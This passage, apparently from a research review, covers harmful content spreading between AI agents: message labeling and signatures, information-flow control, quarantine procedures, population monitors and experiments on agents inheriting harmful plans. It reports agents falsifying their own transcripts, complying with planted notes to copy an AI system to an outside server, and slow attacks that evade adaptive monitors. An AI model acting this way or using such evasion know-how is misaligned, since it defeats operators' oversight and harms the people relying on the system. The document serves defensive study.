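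The fall to 4.2% is encouraging, but it is an average over 14 chosen attacks on one system, and a different mix of attacks would give a different figure. Paul and Nandy argue for layered defenses because they report that adaptive attackers succeed more than 85% of the time against defenses that rely on a single mechanism. But they give no figure for adaptive attackers against the layers themselves, so the 4.2% is best read as the result for attackers who do not adjust to the defense. They also say that every known approach gives up some trustworthiness, usefulness or speed. A check at every boundary adds delay to every message.

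### Source labels and signatures

An agent that knows where a text came from can give it less authority. The simplest way to inform the agent is to label the text. Lee and Tiwari proposed LLM Tagging, in which software adds the sending agent's name to the start of each reply before passing it on, so that the recipient doesn't mistake it for a message from the user.

LLM Tagging alone reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. A model may still obey a text that is labeled as coming from another agent. But adding tagging to an instruction never to modify the user's instructions cut the success rate to 3%, and adding it to a method that wraps other agents' replies in the user's instructions cut it to 16%. Combining tagging with marking stopped every attack. Marking alone had also stopped every attack until the researchers changed the attack to neutralize the marking symbol, after which 76%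 succeeded.

All of these tests used hand-written attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and Lee and Tiwari note that automatically generated attacks can get past such defenses. Nasr and colleagues defeated similar methods with an automated search, so the perfect score for tagging plus marking probably wouldn't hold up against automated attacks. Tagging adds almost no overhead, but its effect depends on how much weight the model gives the label.

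A plain-text label is also easy to forge. With a digital signature, the sender's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that sender and that nobody changed it on the way. The check is a calculation, so it doesn't depend on the model. It stops outsiders who impersonate an agent or alter its messages, but someone has to manage keys for every agent.

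But authentication can't show that an agent hasn't been compromised or that what it says is true, as *MESA* (2026) points out. This matters especially for self-propagating content, which spreads through agents that are who they claim to be. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* observes that an attacker doesn't need access to the channels between agents, because the affected agent relays the content through its normal interface. Recipients often trust the content because agents lower in a hierarchy usually carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them. In the compliance example, the agent would have signed its false approval with a valid key. The 91% drop that Paul and Nandy report for signed messages therefore probably depends more on the recorded origin of the content, or on how many of their attacks involved forgery, than on the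 signatures themselves.

Signatures can also record who authorized a task. *HDP* (2026) proposes a signed record that links an agent's final action to that person, however many agents the task passed through. The design defends against attackers who forge records, reuse them or insert invented steps, as long as nobody has stolen the signing key. But the record can't prove that a later agent is still pursuing the authorized task after reading something harmful.

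### Proof of what happened

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes a protocol that goes a step further and asks for evidence of what a message claims. Suppose an agent asks another to refund $120 and says that a named employee has approved refunds of up to $200 for that order. With ordinary signatures, the recipient knows who made the claim but has only that agent's word for it. In Ghosh's protocol, called Proof-Carrying Messages, the claim is checkable:

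1. Every tool call the agent makes goes through a separate service, the signer, which the agent can't control.
2. The signer records each call in a log that the agent can't write to and in which later changes would be detectable. It also records approvals by named people.
3. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the log records that support its claims, and the signer signs the whole message.
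4. The recipient's software checks the records and rates each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim supported only by the agent's own report never counts as proven.

Permission works similarly. It starts with a person's recorded approval, and each agent that delegates part of it can narrow it but not widen it.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which contained a false claim or some other deception. Its software accepted 10 of these (1.4%). All 10 cited real but outdated evidence, such as a test the code had passed before someone changed it. A2A, a standard protocol for messages between agents, has no such checks and accepted all 712. Models of six protocols in use accepted between 504 and 712, and a combination of three of them still accepted about half. Checking a message took about a millisecond. Running the signer separately from the agents and sending every important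 tool call through it adds more overhead.

The test comes from the protocol's own developer, so an independent attempt to break the protocol would be useful. Of the other 702 false messages, recipients rejected 626 and accepted 76 with the claim flagged as unproven. If a model then decides what to do about an unproven claim, the defense again depends on the model's judgment. Only a fixed rule against acting on such claims would avoid this.

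In the compliance example, the orchestrator could require a person's recorded approval, which a planted text can't produce. But if the company has delegated approvals to the compliance agent, the approval is formally valid, and the record won't show that a planted text caused it. Ghosh acknowledges a similar limit, that a compromised agent can still request anything its permissions allow. The protocol also can't check a message that makes no factual claim, such as a suggestion that a colleague try a certain shortcut.

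### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Information-flow control limits the consequences if untrusted text misleads a model. Most versions for agents start from Simon Willison's two-model design, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) summarizes. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted material. A quarantined model reads that material but has no tools and can only return values.

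Suppose a user asks an assistant to read some meeting notes and email the action items to a colleague. Before anything opens the notes, the privileged model writes a plan: open the file, have the quarantined model extract the action items, and send the result to the colleague's address. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. The privileged model refers to the result by a variable name and doesn't see its text. If the notes contain a planted instruction to delete the user's files, the quarantined model may treat it as a command, but the plan has no step for deleting anything.

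CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this design. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that CaMeL separates the sequence of actions from the data those actions use, and restricts how outside data can influence what the agent does. Unlike warnings, marking or classifiers, the separation holds no matter how easily the quarantined model is manipulated.

It doesn't protect the content, though. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that an injection in a two-model agent can't add a tool call but can make an answer wrong, which the plan then uses. For example, the planted text could change the action items or get the quarantined model to copy private notes into a reply that the plan sends out. To prevent such leaks, the software tags each value with its source and who may see it, and a monitor checks the tags before every tool call.

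Tags can still miss some leaks. If a plan takes one of two routes depending on a private value, an observer can learn something about the value from the route, even though the value never leaves the system. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds such a gap in CaMeL's information tracking. When a program would change a variable only under some private condition, and the condition is false, CaMeL doesn't tag the unchanged variable, even though the lack of change reveals that the condition was false. A software rule can only be as reliable as the tracking it depends on, and the paper argues that this tracking is rarely complete.

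*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a reply drafted by the quarantined model could contain further injections aimed at the user's coworkers. An agent of this kind can therefore pass harmful content to others without acting on it. The next agent is safe if it has the same design, but an ordinary agent may adopt the content. In a network with both kinds of agent, information-flow control reliably limits what the protected agents do, but it limits what they pass on only if the rules also cover outgoing text.

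The label that the software gives a text must also stay attached as agents process the text. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) suggests attaching the verified source to a message when it arrives, keeping it attached when the message enters the agent's memory or contributes to a new result, and checking it before any protected action. This is easy for exact copies, but agents restate what they read, and a text can affect a decision without any of its words appearing in the result. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) built NeuroTaint to track such influence through rewording, decisions and memories that persist between sessions. On 400 test scenarios, it tracked the path from untrusted sources to sensitive actions substantially better than FIDES, an earlier system that tracks labels on data.

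The loss of usefulness seems moderate for a personal assistant. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports "a modest loss in utility" on a standard set of agent tasks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* predicts little loss for most uses, because an assistant should rarely need to take new instructions from the material it reads.

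Agents that work in teams regularly take new instructions from each other. If the software treats every message between agents as untrusted data, no agent can delegate work, but if it trusts those messages, an affected agent can again decide what the others do. *Language-Based Agent Control* uses a more flexible rule that could help. The software gives each agent a running label that summarizes everything the agent has read, and the label determines which tools it may use. In a team, an orchestrator's instructions would have full authority if it wrote them before reading anything from outside, and less if it wrote them afterwards. However, an agent that reads widely would soon lose most of its authority, and a person would have to approve its more consequential requests or give it a fresh context.

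## Limiting contact, quarantining agents and monitoring for spread

Filters, labels and signatures protect only the channels an operator knows about, and the message board that OpenAI's agents made was not one of them. Operators can also act on the network itself by separating groups of agents, isolating agents that seem to carry harmful content, and monitoring the whole population for spread. In the epidemic model, separation lowers the contact rate λ, while isolation and monitoring raise the recovery rate γ. These measures work even if the agents misjudge what they read, but the operator has to determine which agents to isolate and when.

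### Firebreaks between groups of agents

A firebreak has to close every route by which text could get from one group to another, and agents that never message each other may still share a good deal. Wu and colleagues list networks, workspaces, credentials, caches, proxies, objects in shared applications, and outside websites that agents can write to. An operator can separate most of these:

- Separate networks stop a program in one group from connecting directly to a program in the other.
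- Separate workspaces stop one run from reading or overwriting another's files.
- Separate credentials stop two agents from leaving each other notes in the same account. They also let the operator lock out one group without stopping the rest.
- Separate memory stores stop a bad entry from reaching later sessions in other groups.

If two groups need to communicate, the operator can limit how many messages each agent sends per hour. In the model by Niu and colleagues, removing links achieves little if agents then send the same total number of messages to their remaining recipients. A cap on total messages avoids that problem. It would also mainly affect the few agents that cause most transmissions, provided they spread content by sending messages, but it wouldn't slow an agent whose shared documents have many readers.

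The operator can also require a person or a checking program to approve each item at the crossing point. This is practical only if little needs to cross. A crossing that accepts only a number or a test result is safer than one that accepts free text, because it leaves less room for an instruction. *AgentSys* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single system. Worker agents read outside material in isolated contexts, and a validator checks the tool calls they propose. If the validator refuses a call, a language model removes anything resembling an instruction from the material, and the worker tries again. After a limited number of failures, the worker stops, and the agent above it receives only a preset error message.

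A slightly leaky barrier between groups of agents may stop a small outbreak but not a large one. Suppose each infected agent has an independent 2% chance of getting the content across. With 7 infected agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. With 100, it is about 87%.

Spread is also harder to contain between companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a company's agents can receive content from another organization's agent along a path the company can neither see nor control. The company can still screen content where it enters its own systems, but it can't find the source or clean it.

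### Testing whether a gap exists

Software that looks separated may not be. Wu and colleagues audited 14 deployment cases from 15 public code repositories, covering agents that write code, browse the web, operate desktops and phones, or use business software. They traced the default settings and published launch instructions, and ran five tests on their own machines. These are some of the cases:

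| Deployment | What separate runs share | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | A default container network | Data passed from one container to the other |
| Harbor | No common network | A direct read from the other container timed out |
| SWE-bench Pro (scoring) | A workspace for attempts at the same task | One attempt could overwrite another's files |
| WebArena through BrowserGym | Application addresses and accounts | Possible channel, found by reading the code |
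| Inspect (generated templates) | No network in the sandbox | Separation found by reading the code |
| τ-bench (retail tasks) | No data | Each trial loaded its own independent copy |

The fresh markers in the mini-SWE-agent test were random strings that had never existed before. An operator can run the same kind of test on any pair of agents:

1. Try to read the marker from the second run before it exists, and confirm that the read fails.
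2. Generate the marker and write it in the first run.
3. Try to read it from the second run, using only the tools an agent there would have.
4. Repeat after the first run has ended, to find channels that persist.

If the second run receives the exact string, a path exists, because it couldn't have got the string from anywhere else. A failed read is weaker evidence, since it rules out only the route the test used. In the Harbor test, the researchers also checked that the sending container could read its own marker, so the failure wasn't due to a missing file.

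In mini-SWE-agent, turning off the receiving container's network blocked the read, and local commands still worked. Giving each trial its own network should also prevent the read. For the scoring problem, Wu and colleagues recommend a separate workspace for every run, task and attempt.

The audit doesn't show how common such gaps are, because the researchers chose the cases deliberately. It also doesn't show that agents would find the gaps unaided, though the behavior of OpenAI's agents suggests that some would look for them. Companies often run the same test suite on different infrastructure, so operators need to test their own deployment rather than rely on the suite's name or default settings.

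### What computer worms showed about speed and coverage

Network operators faced a similar problem in the early 2000s with worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine through a flaw in the software. In July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Fixing the flaw on most of the affected machines took sixteen days, which was too slow to stop the outbreak.

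Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), simulated two ways of containing such a worm. With address blocking, machines ignore traffic from a list of known infected machines. With content filtering, they discard traffic that matches the worm's code. They counted containment as fully effective if it almost always kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. To meet that standard, even with every machine taking part, each infected machine had to be blocked within 20 minutes of its infection, or content filtering had to begin within two hours of the first infection.

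The 20-minute limit follows from the reproduction number. An infected machine tried 10 random addresses a second out of 2³², of which 360,000 were vulnerable. On average, it therefore found a vulnerable machine every

2³² / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,190 seconds

or about 20 minutes. If the others block it sooner than that, it infects fewer than one further machine on average. Content filtering allows more time because a single sample of the worm protects everyone, while address blocking has to catch each newly infected machine separately.

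Faster worms left much less time to respond. If a worm made 100 infection attempts a second, address blocking had to start within 3 minutes, or content filtering within 18, to keep infections to 10%. At 1,000 attempts a second, even content filtering had to start within 2 minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that containment had to be automatic.

Coverage mattered as much as speed. Code-Red still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when content filters surrounded the customers of 75% of the Internet's member networks. Filters at the 40 largest service providers kept it below 5%, because those providers carried traffic between almost all the others. But a worm making 100 infection attempts a second reached 18% of machines even when the 100 largest providers filtered 99.7% of paths, however quickly they reacted. These results suggest placing checks on agents where most of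 their traffic passes, such as at an orchestrator or a shared memory, and assuming that harmful content could still spread through a few open paths.

A different approach slows the infected machine itself. Williamson noted in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. A throttle therefore limits the rate of connections to new machines. Twycross and Williamson reported in *Implementing and Testing a Virus Throttle* (2003) that the throttle stopped a real worm, Nimda-D, in under a second. Williamson also designed a version for email. Moore and colleagues estimated that throttles on every machine could slow a worm up to tenfold without much effect on ordinary traffic, but that the worm would still spread exponentially.

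### The cost of reacting late

The formula that Moore and colleagues used for worms also shows what delay costs among agents. If one of N agents is infected at the start and nobody intervenes, the number infected after t hours is

I(t) = N e^(βt) / (N − 1 + e^(βt))

where β is the number of agents that one infected agent infects per hour while almost all the others are clean. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and each infected agent exposes 5 others an hour, of which 20% adopt the content. Then β is 5 × 0.2 = 1. The number infected is about 7 after two hours, 52 after four, 288 after six and 749 after eight. If message limits halve the number of exposures, it takes eight hours to reach 52 instead of four. Slowing the spread therefore gives the operator more time, but only helps if someone uses it.

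These figures are illustrative and assume that agents mix at random and never recover on their own. But they suggest that waiting until staff arrive the next morning could easily be too late. OpenAI's agents, for example, gathered on their message board within hours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that fast, adaptive spread can outpace a manual response, and that there may be no central server to shut down.

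### Where the comparison with worms fails

Content filtering did well against worms because every copy contained the same code. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that if a worm changed its form with each copy, every infected machine would need its own filter, and content filtering would work no better than address blocking. Agents can reword what they pass on, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the possibility of a compromised agent adapting malicious instructions as it goes. However, in the chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents copied harmful instructions mostly word for word and reworded mainly the ideologies. An exact-text filter might therefore be quite useful against some harmful content and nearly useless against the rest.

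Throttling also transfers poorly from computer worms to AI agents. A worm can be detected because it contacts unfamiliar machines at a high rate, but harmful text can spread in messages and documents that agents would have sent anyway. A strict limit would also restrict orchestrators even when nothing was wrong, because they contact many agents as part of their job.

A repaired machine is immune to the same worm, while a reset agent is as susceptible as before. However, unlike the Internet's operators, a company that runs all its own agents can suspend every channel it controls without negotiating with dozens of service providers.

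### Quarantine, step by step

Wu and colleagues outline a response to an infected session, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds measures for memory, credentials and backups. Together they suggest the following procedure:

1. Detection. A monitor flags a session that keeps attempting forbidden actions, writes unexpectedly to shared files, or returns to a bad plan after correction. The monitor's logs and its power to intervene should be outside the agents' control, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts.
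2. Suspension of outbound messages. The software stops the session from sending messages, writing to shared files, synchronizing data or forwarding anything automatically. It makes sense to include agents that recently read the session's output, since some may be infected but not yet show it.
3. Revocation of pending permissions. The operator cancels approved actions that have not yet run, along with the agent's credentials. Otherwise another session may finish the job, as models often did with harmful half-finished work in the RogueHandoff test by Wu and colleagues.
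4. Reset and cleaning. The agent gets a fresh context, and the operator rebuilds its memory and configuration from a protected backup. The backup has to be older than the infection, so someone must first establish when the content arrived.
5. Reconnection. The operator checks the agent before letting it communicate freely again.

The last step has a precedent in computer security. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) describes products that admit a computer to a private network only if its security updates are current and its antivirus software reports it clean. Some send rejected computers to a restricted part of the network. An operator could similarly put a reset agent in a restricted group, expose it to a harmless imitation of the content and see whether it passes the imitation on. If it does, the operator should add a warning or a filter before reconnecting it.

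An operator can take most of these steps without understanding how the content works, which is useful when no filter for it exists yet.

Cleaning an agent doesn't correct the work that other agents have built on its output. *PropGuard* (2026) tries to do both. It traces harmful content back through the messages to the agent that first received it, and has a language model repair the contaminated part of that agent's state, such as its memory or a tool's output. The model then writes a new answer to the original task, and the other agents redo the later work from there. Redoing the work can't undo actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. The repairing model also has to read the contaminated material, which could mislead it.

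### Why resetting agents one at a time can fail

Suppose an operator resets infected agents steadily, and each returns to work among agents that still carry the content. Let i be the infected share of the population. New infections arise at rate λq · i(1 − i), because an infected agent can infect only clean ones, and resets clear infections at rate γi. The two balance when

i = 1 − γ/(λq) = 1 − 1/R₀

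With a reproduction number of 4, about 75% of agents are infected at any moment, however long the operator keeps resetting them at that pace. The operator can stop this cycle of reinfection by suspending all messages within the group and resetting every agent before reconnecting any. The operator can also lower q by making reset agents more resistant. Shared documents and memory stores need cleaning at the same time.

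In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which agents answered questions over several rounds of messages while a few attack agents tried to mislead the others. The researchers distinguish attack agents from infected agents, which start out behaving correctly but turn to harmful or wrong answers under the attackers' influence. When the defense dealt only with the attack agents, the infected agents continued the attack. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when the defense dealt with both groups.

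The INFA-Guard defense trains a neural network on the pattern of messages to estimate the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. Infection has to come from a neighbor, so INFA-Guard checks any agent that looks infected but has no suspicious neighbor. If the agent is more than two links from any known attacker and its infection probability isn't rising, INFA-Guard treats it as a false alarm. Otherwise, it treats this as a sign that it has missed an infected or attacking neighbor. It then replaces attackers with copies of an agent that seems clean and uses a language model to rewrite the replies of infected agents.

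An earlier defense, G-Safeguard, also uses the pattern of messages to detect attackers, but it cuts the attackers' links and doesn't treat infected agents separately. The table gives results after three rounds. Attack success is the share of agents that behaved harmfully or incorrectly. Defense success is the share of tasks in which the majority vote was correct. For tool attacks, it is the share in which most agents resisted.

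| Model | Attack | Attack success: none / G-Safeguard / INFA-Guard | Defense success: none / G-Safeguard / INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Misleading prompts (commonsense questions) | 59.3% / 31.7% / 23.3% | 41.7% / 68.3% / 76.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Tools | 67.5% / 13.1% / 2.1% | 33.3% / 88.7% / 98.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Memory | 38.3% / 18.0% / 6.1% | 63.3% / 83.3% / 96.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | Misleading prompts (commonsense questions) | 79.3% / 26.3% / 13.4% | 16.7% / 78.3% / 86.7% |
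| Qwen3-235B | Tools | 14.3% / 7.3% / 3.7% | 86.7% / 93.3% / 98.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Memory | 44.0% / 13.3% / 8.7% | 53.3% / 88.3% / 91.7% |

With two further question sets for each model included, attack success averaged 43% with no defense, 16% with G-Safeguard and 10% with INFA-Guard. Most of the improvement therefore came from dealing with the attackers. Treating infected agents separately from attackers helped further in most tests, though the two defenses tied on school mathematics. INFA-Guard also worked in groups of 50 agents without retraining, reducing attack success from 17.3% to 9.2%. It increased the amount of text the models had to process by 7% to 9%.

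INFA-Guard would probably do worse against a determined attacker than these results suggest, because the tests used fixed collections of attacks and old models. It can act only after processing at least one round of messages, and some agents may be infected by then. It was also trained on labeled examples of attacks, which new kinds of content may not resemble.

The same experiments show that a badly aimed defense can be worse than none. AgentXposed questions agents to find those with bad intentions and, in one mode, isolates them. On mathematics questions with GPT-4o mini, 35.7% of agents went wrong under this mode, compared with 18.0% with no defense. Under a gentler mode, which corrects suspects instead of isolating them, 26.7% went wrong, so isolation can't be the only cause.

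### Signs that no single transcript shows

A monitor that reads one transcript at a time can miss an outbreak, because each agent may be doing something that looks minor or has an innocent explanation. Several signs appear only when someone compares agents:

- Agents on unrelated tasks begin to use the same unusual phrase.
- Many agents write similar text to memory, especially to files that load at every start.
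- References to one file, address or idea suddenly become common.
- The behavior appears in agents in the order in which they read each other's messages.

The last sign is the best evidence of actual spread, but it requires records of which agents read what. Without them, a common cause is hard to rule out.

*Behind the Prompt* (2026) demonstrates one way to test for spread using public posts. It tracked references to 47 capabilities, such as programming tools and ways of attacking other agents, among 18,350 agents in 1,818 online communities. To separate spread from independent adoption, the researchers shuffled the dates of the references 1,000 times while keeping each agent in its own communities. If the real sequence looks no more like an epidemic than the shuffled ones, there is little reason to think that the references spread. A more epidemic-like sequence still doesn't prove contagion,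 because a news story could prompt many agents to mention the same thing in quick succession. A reference also doesn't show that an agent adopted the capability. About 1.5% of posts contained material related to prompt injection, but an agent may mention an attack to warn others.

Searching for fixed phrases also misses paraphrases. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that could catch more of them. It converts each agent's context into numbers that represent its content, then groups similar contexts. When a group passes a threshold, a language model reads the related contexts side by side and judges whether they belong to one campaign. Because the language model reads only suspicious groups, the monitor is meant to handle up to millions of transcripts without slowing most users down. It is designed to catch attackers who split a harmful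 task into innocent-looking pieces across many accounts, but content spreading between agents should also produce groups of related contexts. But if the content changes enough as it spreads, later versions may end up in a different group.

### False alarms and slow change

Useful discoveries spread in much the same way as harmful content. If one agent finds a better way to run a test, others will repeat the tip, save it to memory and pass it on. A population monitor can therefore show that something is spreading, but a person or another model still has to read the content to judge whether it is harmful. A reasonable compromise is to limit messages automatically at the first alarm and wait for that review before imposing a full quarantine.

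Monitors also have to allow for ordinary change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, borrowed a method from factory quality control. Their monitor regularly asks every agent the same questions and condenses the answers into one number for the whole population. It raises an alarm when that number leaves the range

μ ± kσ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation over a reference period, and k sets the sensitivity. If the number varies according to a normal distribution and k is 3, a healthy population sets off a false alarm about once in 370 readings, or every 15 days with hourly readings.

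The researchers tested the monitor on five GPT-4o mini agents that learned from each other as the correct answers to some questions changed. A fixed reference period soon produced repeated false alarms, because normal learning had moved the population out of range. A reference period covering only the latest 200 steps solved that problem, but the range then moved along with the population, which could hide a slow attack. When one agent switched to giving a planted answer up to 75% of the time, the monitor caught the change if it took 10 steps but mostly missed it if it took 800. The slow attack also left the other agents less accurate than the fast one did.

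Helm and colleagues prove that a slow enough attacker can evade any monitor of this adaptive kind, up to some limit on the damage, and conjecture that every monitor faces a similar trade-off. A fast outbreak, where delay does the most harm, should be easier to catch than the gradual change of values through memory that Mallen describes. An operator could run a fixed monitor alongside the adaptive one and have someone review the fixed monitor's alarms, though that takes more staff time. As tested, the method isn't ready for live use, because it calculates each reading from the whole record, including later steps.

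Research on these problems is at an early stage. Xu and colleagues, whose survey mainly covers work from 2022 to 2025, found that defenses for single models were well established but that research on risks from interaction among agents was still largely exploratory.

### What isolation costs

Isolating agents from one another has very little downside when they are meant to work alone, as in most test suites. The operator has to set up separate networks and accounts, but loses no collaboration because the agents don't need to communicate.

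Isolation has greater drawbacks in a working team, where agents with separate memories repeat each other's work and can't learn from each other's mistakes. In the model by Niu and colleagues, agents also need a minimum number of neighbors to check their judgments, so strong isolation can protect a team from contagion but make it wrong more often. Requiring approval whenever a message crosses a boundary adds delay, and people who have to approve hundreds of routine messages will probably stop reading them carefully.

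Quarantine disrupts work only after an alarm goes off, but false alarms can make the disruption large. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of a company's 1,000 agents each day, and the company isolates each of them along with 10 recent contacts. If these groups don't overlap, the company loses the use of 110 agents a day, or 11% of the total, until someone clears them. Isolating only the flagged agents would reduce the loss to 10 a day, but in a real outbreak their infected contacts would keep running. How widely to isolate should therefore depend on how quickly the content seems to spread and how much harm it could do.

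Operators don't yet have the measurements to set these limits well. Wu and colleagues want containment tests to report false alarms, how long detection and containment take, the harm prevented, and the effect on legitimate collaboration. Until such results exist, the easiest measures to justify are closing channels that nobody needs and rehearsing a full suspension of the rest.

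## Whether agents that behave well alone resist harmful content from other agents

Relying on training assumes that a model that behaves well alone will also resist harmful content from other agents. If so, training already covers much of the risk, but otherwise a low failure rate in ordinary tests is falsely reassuring. "Behaving well alone" can mean either doing no harm on ordinary tasks or refusing when a user openly asks for harm. Refusal seems to be the better guide to how a model treats harmful work it inherits, though still an optimistic one.

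### The RogueHandoff-20 test

Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20 to measure what a model does when it takes over a harmful plan already under way. Its 20 scenarios are office and technical jobs, such as releasing software, refunding customers, preserving legal records and shutting down an AI model. In each one the agent has four tools. Two only read information, including the fact that rules out the harmful action. A third carries out that action, and a fourth lets the agent finish the job safely.

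Each model went through every scenario under three conditions:

1. Normal task. The model gets a legitimate job and no harmful request.
2. Direct request. A message asks the model for the harmful action.
3. Inherited plan. The model receives the history of a session in progress, which contains the same harmful request word for word, the earlier agent's reasoning, the results of both reading tools and a harmful tool call that has not yet run. The new message says only "Continue".

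A version of Qwen3.8-27B with weakened refusals wrote the histories. The researchers let each harmful call run once in an isolated simulator to check its effect, then cut the history just before the result. They scored harm from a protected log of what the tools did, counting only harmful actions that the recipient executed after taking over, not harmful talk or failed attempts.

| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Inherited plan | Scenarios that turned harmful / turned safe |
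|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 2 / 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 9 / 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 7 / 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 7 / 0 |

The last column compares the inherited plan with the direct request, scenario by scenario. For DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.004 and 0.016 respectively, uncorrected for multiple tests). The increase is less certain for GLM-5.3 Flash, and Qwen3.8-27B obeyed so many direct requests that its rate could hardly rise.

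All four models did little or no harm on normal tasks, so their behavior on those tasks is almost no help in predicting the results in the third column. Refusal of direct requests is a better predictor, because the four models come in the same order in both columns, but it underestimates how often models carry out inherited plans. GLM-5.3 Flash refused or otherwise avoided nine in ten direct requests and still carried out 40% of the inherited plans.

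Two more services did not accept an unfinished tool call in a history, so the researchers wrote the call out as text. The harm rate rose from 60% to 100% on another DeepSeek V4 Flash service, and from 21% to 53% on a model that a third party offers as GPT-5.5.

### The effect of a complete pending action

Wu and colleagues also gave two of the models histories cut off after roughly a quarter, half or three quarters of the earlier agent's output. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 5%, 20% and 5% of these runs, compared with 40% for the complete history. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm at any of the three cuts, but did harm in 85% of runs with the complete history. All six of GLM-5.3 Flash's harmful runs with shortened histories came from the 22 histories that ended in a complete tool call. The other 38 broke off in the middle of reasoning or text.

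DeepSeek's zeros are not evidence of resistance, because inaction and good judgment can get the same score on a test that counts only harm. DeepSeek never finished the job safely in its 60 shortened runs. It timed out in 22 and left the job unresolved in the other 38.

The researchers offer four explanations for why a model might carry on with a harmful plan:

- Authorization laundering: the model treats the earlier agent's intention as if somebody had already approved it.
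- Continuation inertia: the model takes the obvious next step without reopening the original decision.
- Evidence-intent binding: the accurate observations in the history make the harmful action that follows them look sound.
- Structured-action priming: a complete tool call carries more weight than the same proposal in prose.

They think the last two explanations fit the jump best, but the experiment can't separate the four because a longer history also contains more reasoning and more evidence. They propose testing all eight combinations of observations, plan and pending call. Using a harmless pending call would show whether models run any call that is pending, and adding a new message that forbids the action would show whether the new instruction overrides the history.

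The choice of defense depends on the cause. If the harmful behavior comes mainly from the pending call, software could drop unexecuted calls whenever a new agent takes over a session, without any retraining. If models assume that earlier work was approved, dropping the call would probably not be enough, because the model could propose it again.

### How much the test supports the inference

The test is small, with only one run of each condition per scenario. Finding no harm in 20 normal tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to 13.9%, so it doesn't show that spontaneous harm is rare. But that uncertainty is far too small to account for a rate of 85% or 95%. All the histories came from one modified model, whose style of reasoning may work better on some recipients than others. None of the four main models is a flagship from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the researchers could not verify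 which model was behind the service labeled GPT-5.5.

No one measured whether recipients passed the plan on to other agents, either. A recipient can do harm by carrying out the plan without spreading it, so the figures of 40% to 95% can't simply be used as the adoption probability q in an outbreak formula.

Comparing normal tasks with inherited plans also exaggerates the effect of inheritance, because the inherited history includes an explicit harmful request and the normal task doesn't. Qwen3.8-27B went from 0% on normal tasks to 95% with inherited plans, but a direct request alone accounted for 90 of those points. The increase over direct requests, which ranged from 5 to 45 percentage points, is the relevant measure of inheritance's effect.

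RogueHandoff-20 is stronger evidence about sessions that resume after going wrong, or that pass from one model to another, than about ideas that come from a peer agent. The recipient sees the history as its own earlier session, with the harmful request at the start and a new instruction to continue at the end, so it could fairly conclude that the same user still wants the same thing. A message from an unfamiliar agent has much less authority, and in the chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents were warier when they believed they were on a social network.

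### Frontier models that inherit goals and work

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* tested models that RogueHandoff-20 lacks, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the first agent's prompt stated a harmful goal, that agent left a note about it, and a second agent with a neutral prompt acted on the note in 58% of runs. This happened in 18% of runs when the prompt described only the first agent's values. When the first agent had an ordinary prompt, the second agent never took the harmful action.

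That control is the clearest evidence so far against inferring safety from good behavior alone. Adding a note caused models that had done no harm to do harm frequently on the same tasks. With a stated goal, the rates ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Resistance to one kind of harmful text evidently doesn't always extend to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate here but was one of the two most resistant models in the chain experiments, where it objected to messages that included requests to copy them. A note in its own memory contains no such request and doesn't come from a stranger.

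Using the same model for both agents can hide how susceptible it is. In a scenario about copying an AI system to an outside server, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on its own notes in one of eight runs, but on notes by the weaker GPT-5 Mini in five of eight. In most such pairs, the second model nearly always complied when the researchers planted the note directly. Its rate with its own notes had been low because it tended not to write the goal down, rather than because it resisted following it.

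Training still seems to make some difference. Plainly harmful goals succeeded in 48% of runs, compared with 68% for goals that were wrong only in context, such as secretly softening a user's email. In longer tests with unrelated sessions in between, a Gemini 3.1 Pro session labeled the server plan a rogue attempt to persist and wrote a warning into memory. The plan then failed. The researchers had searched for prompts that would make each model's sequence succeed, so the rates show what is possible, not how often such sequences would succeed in ordinary use.

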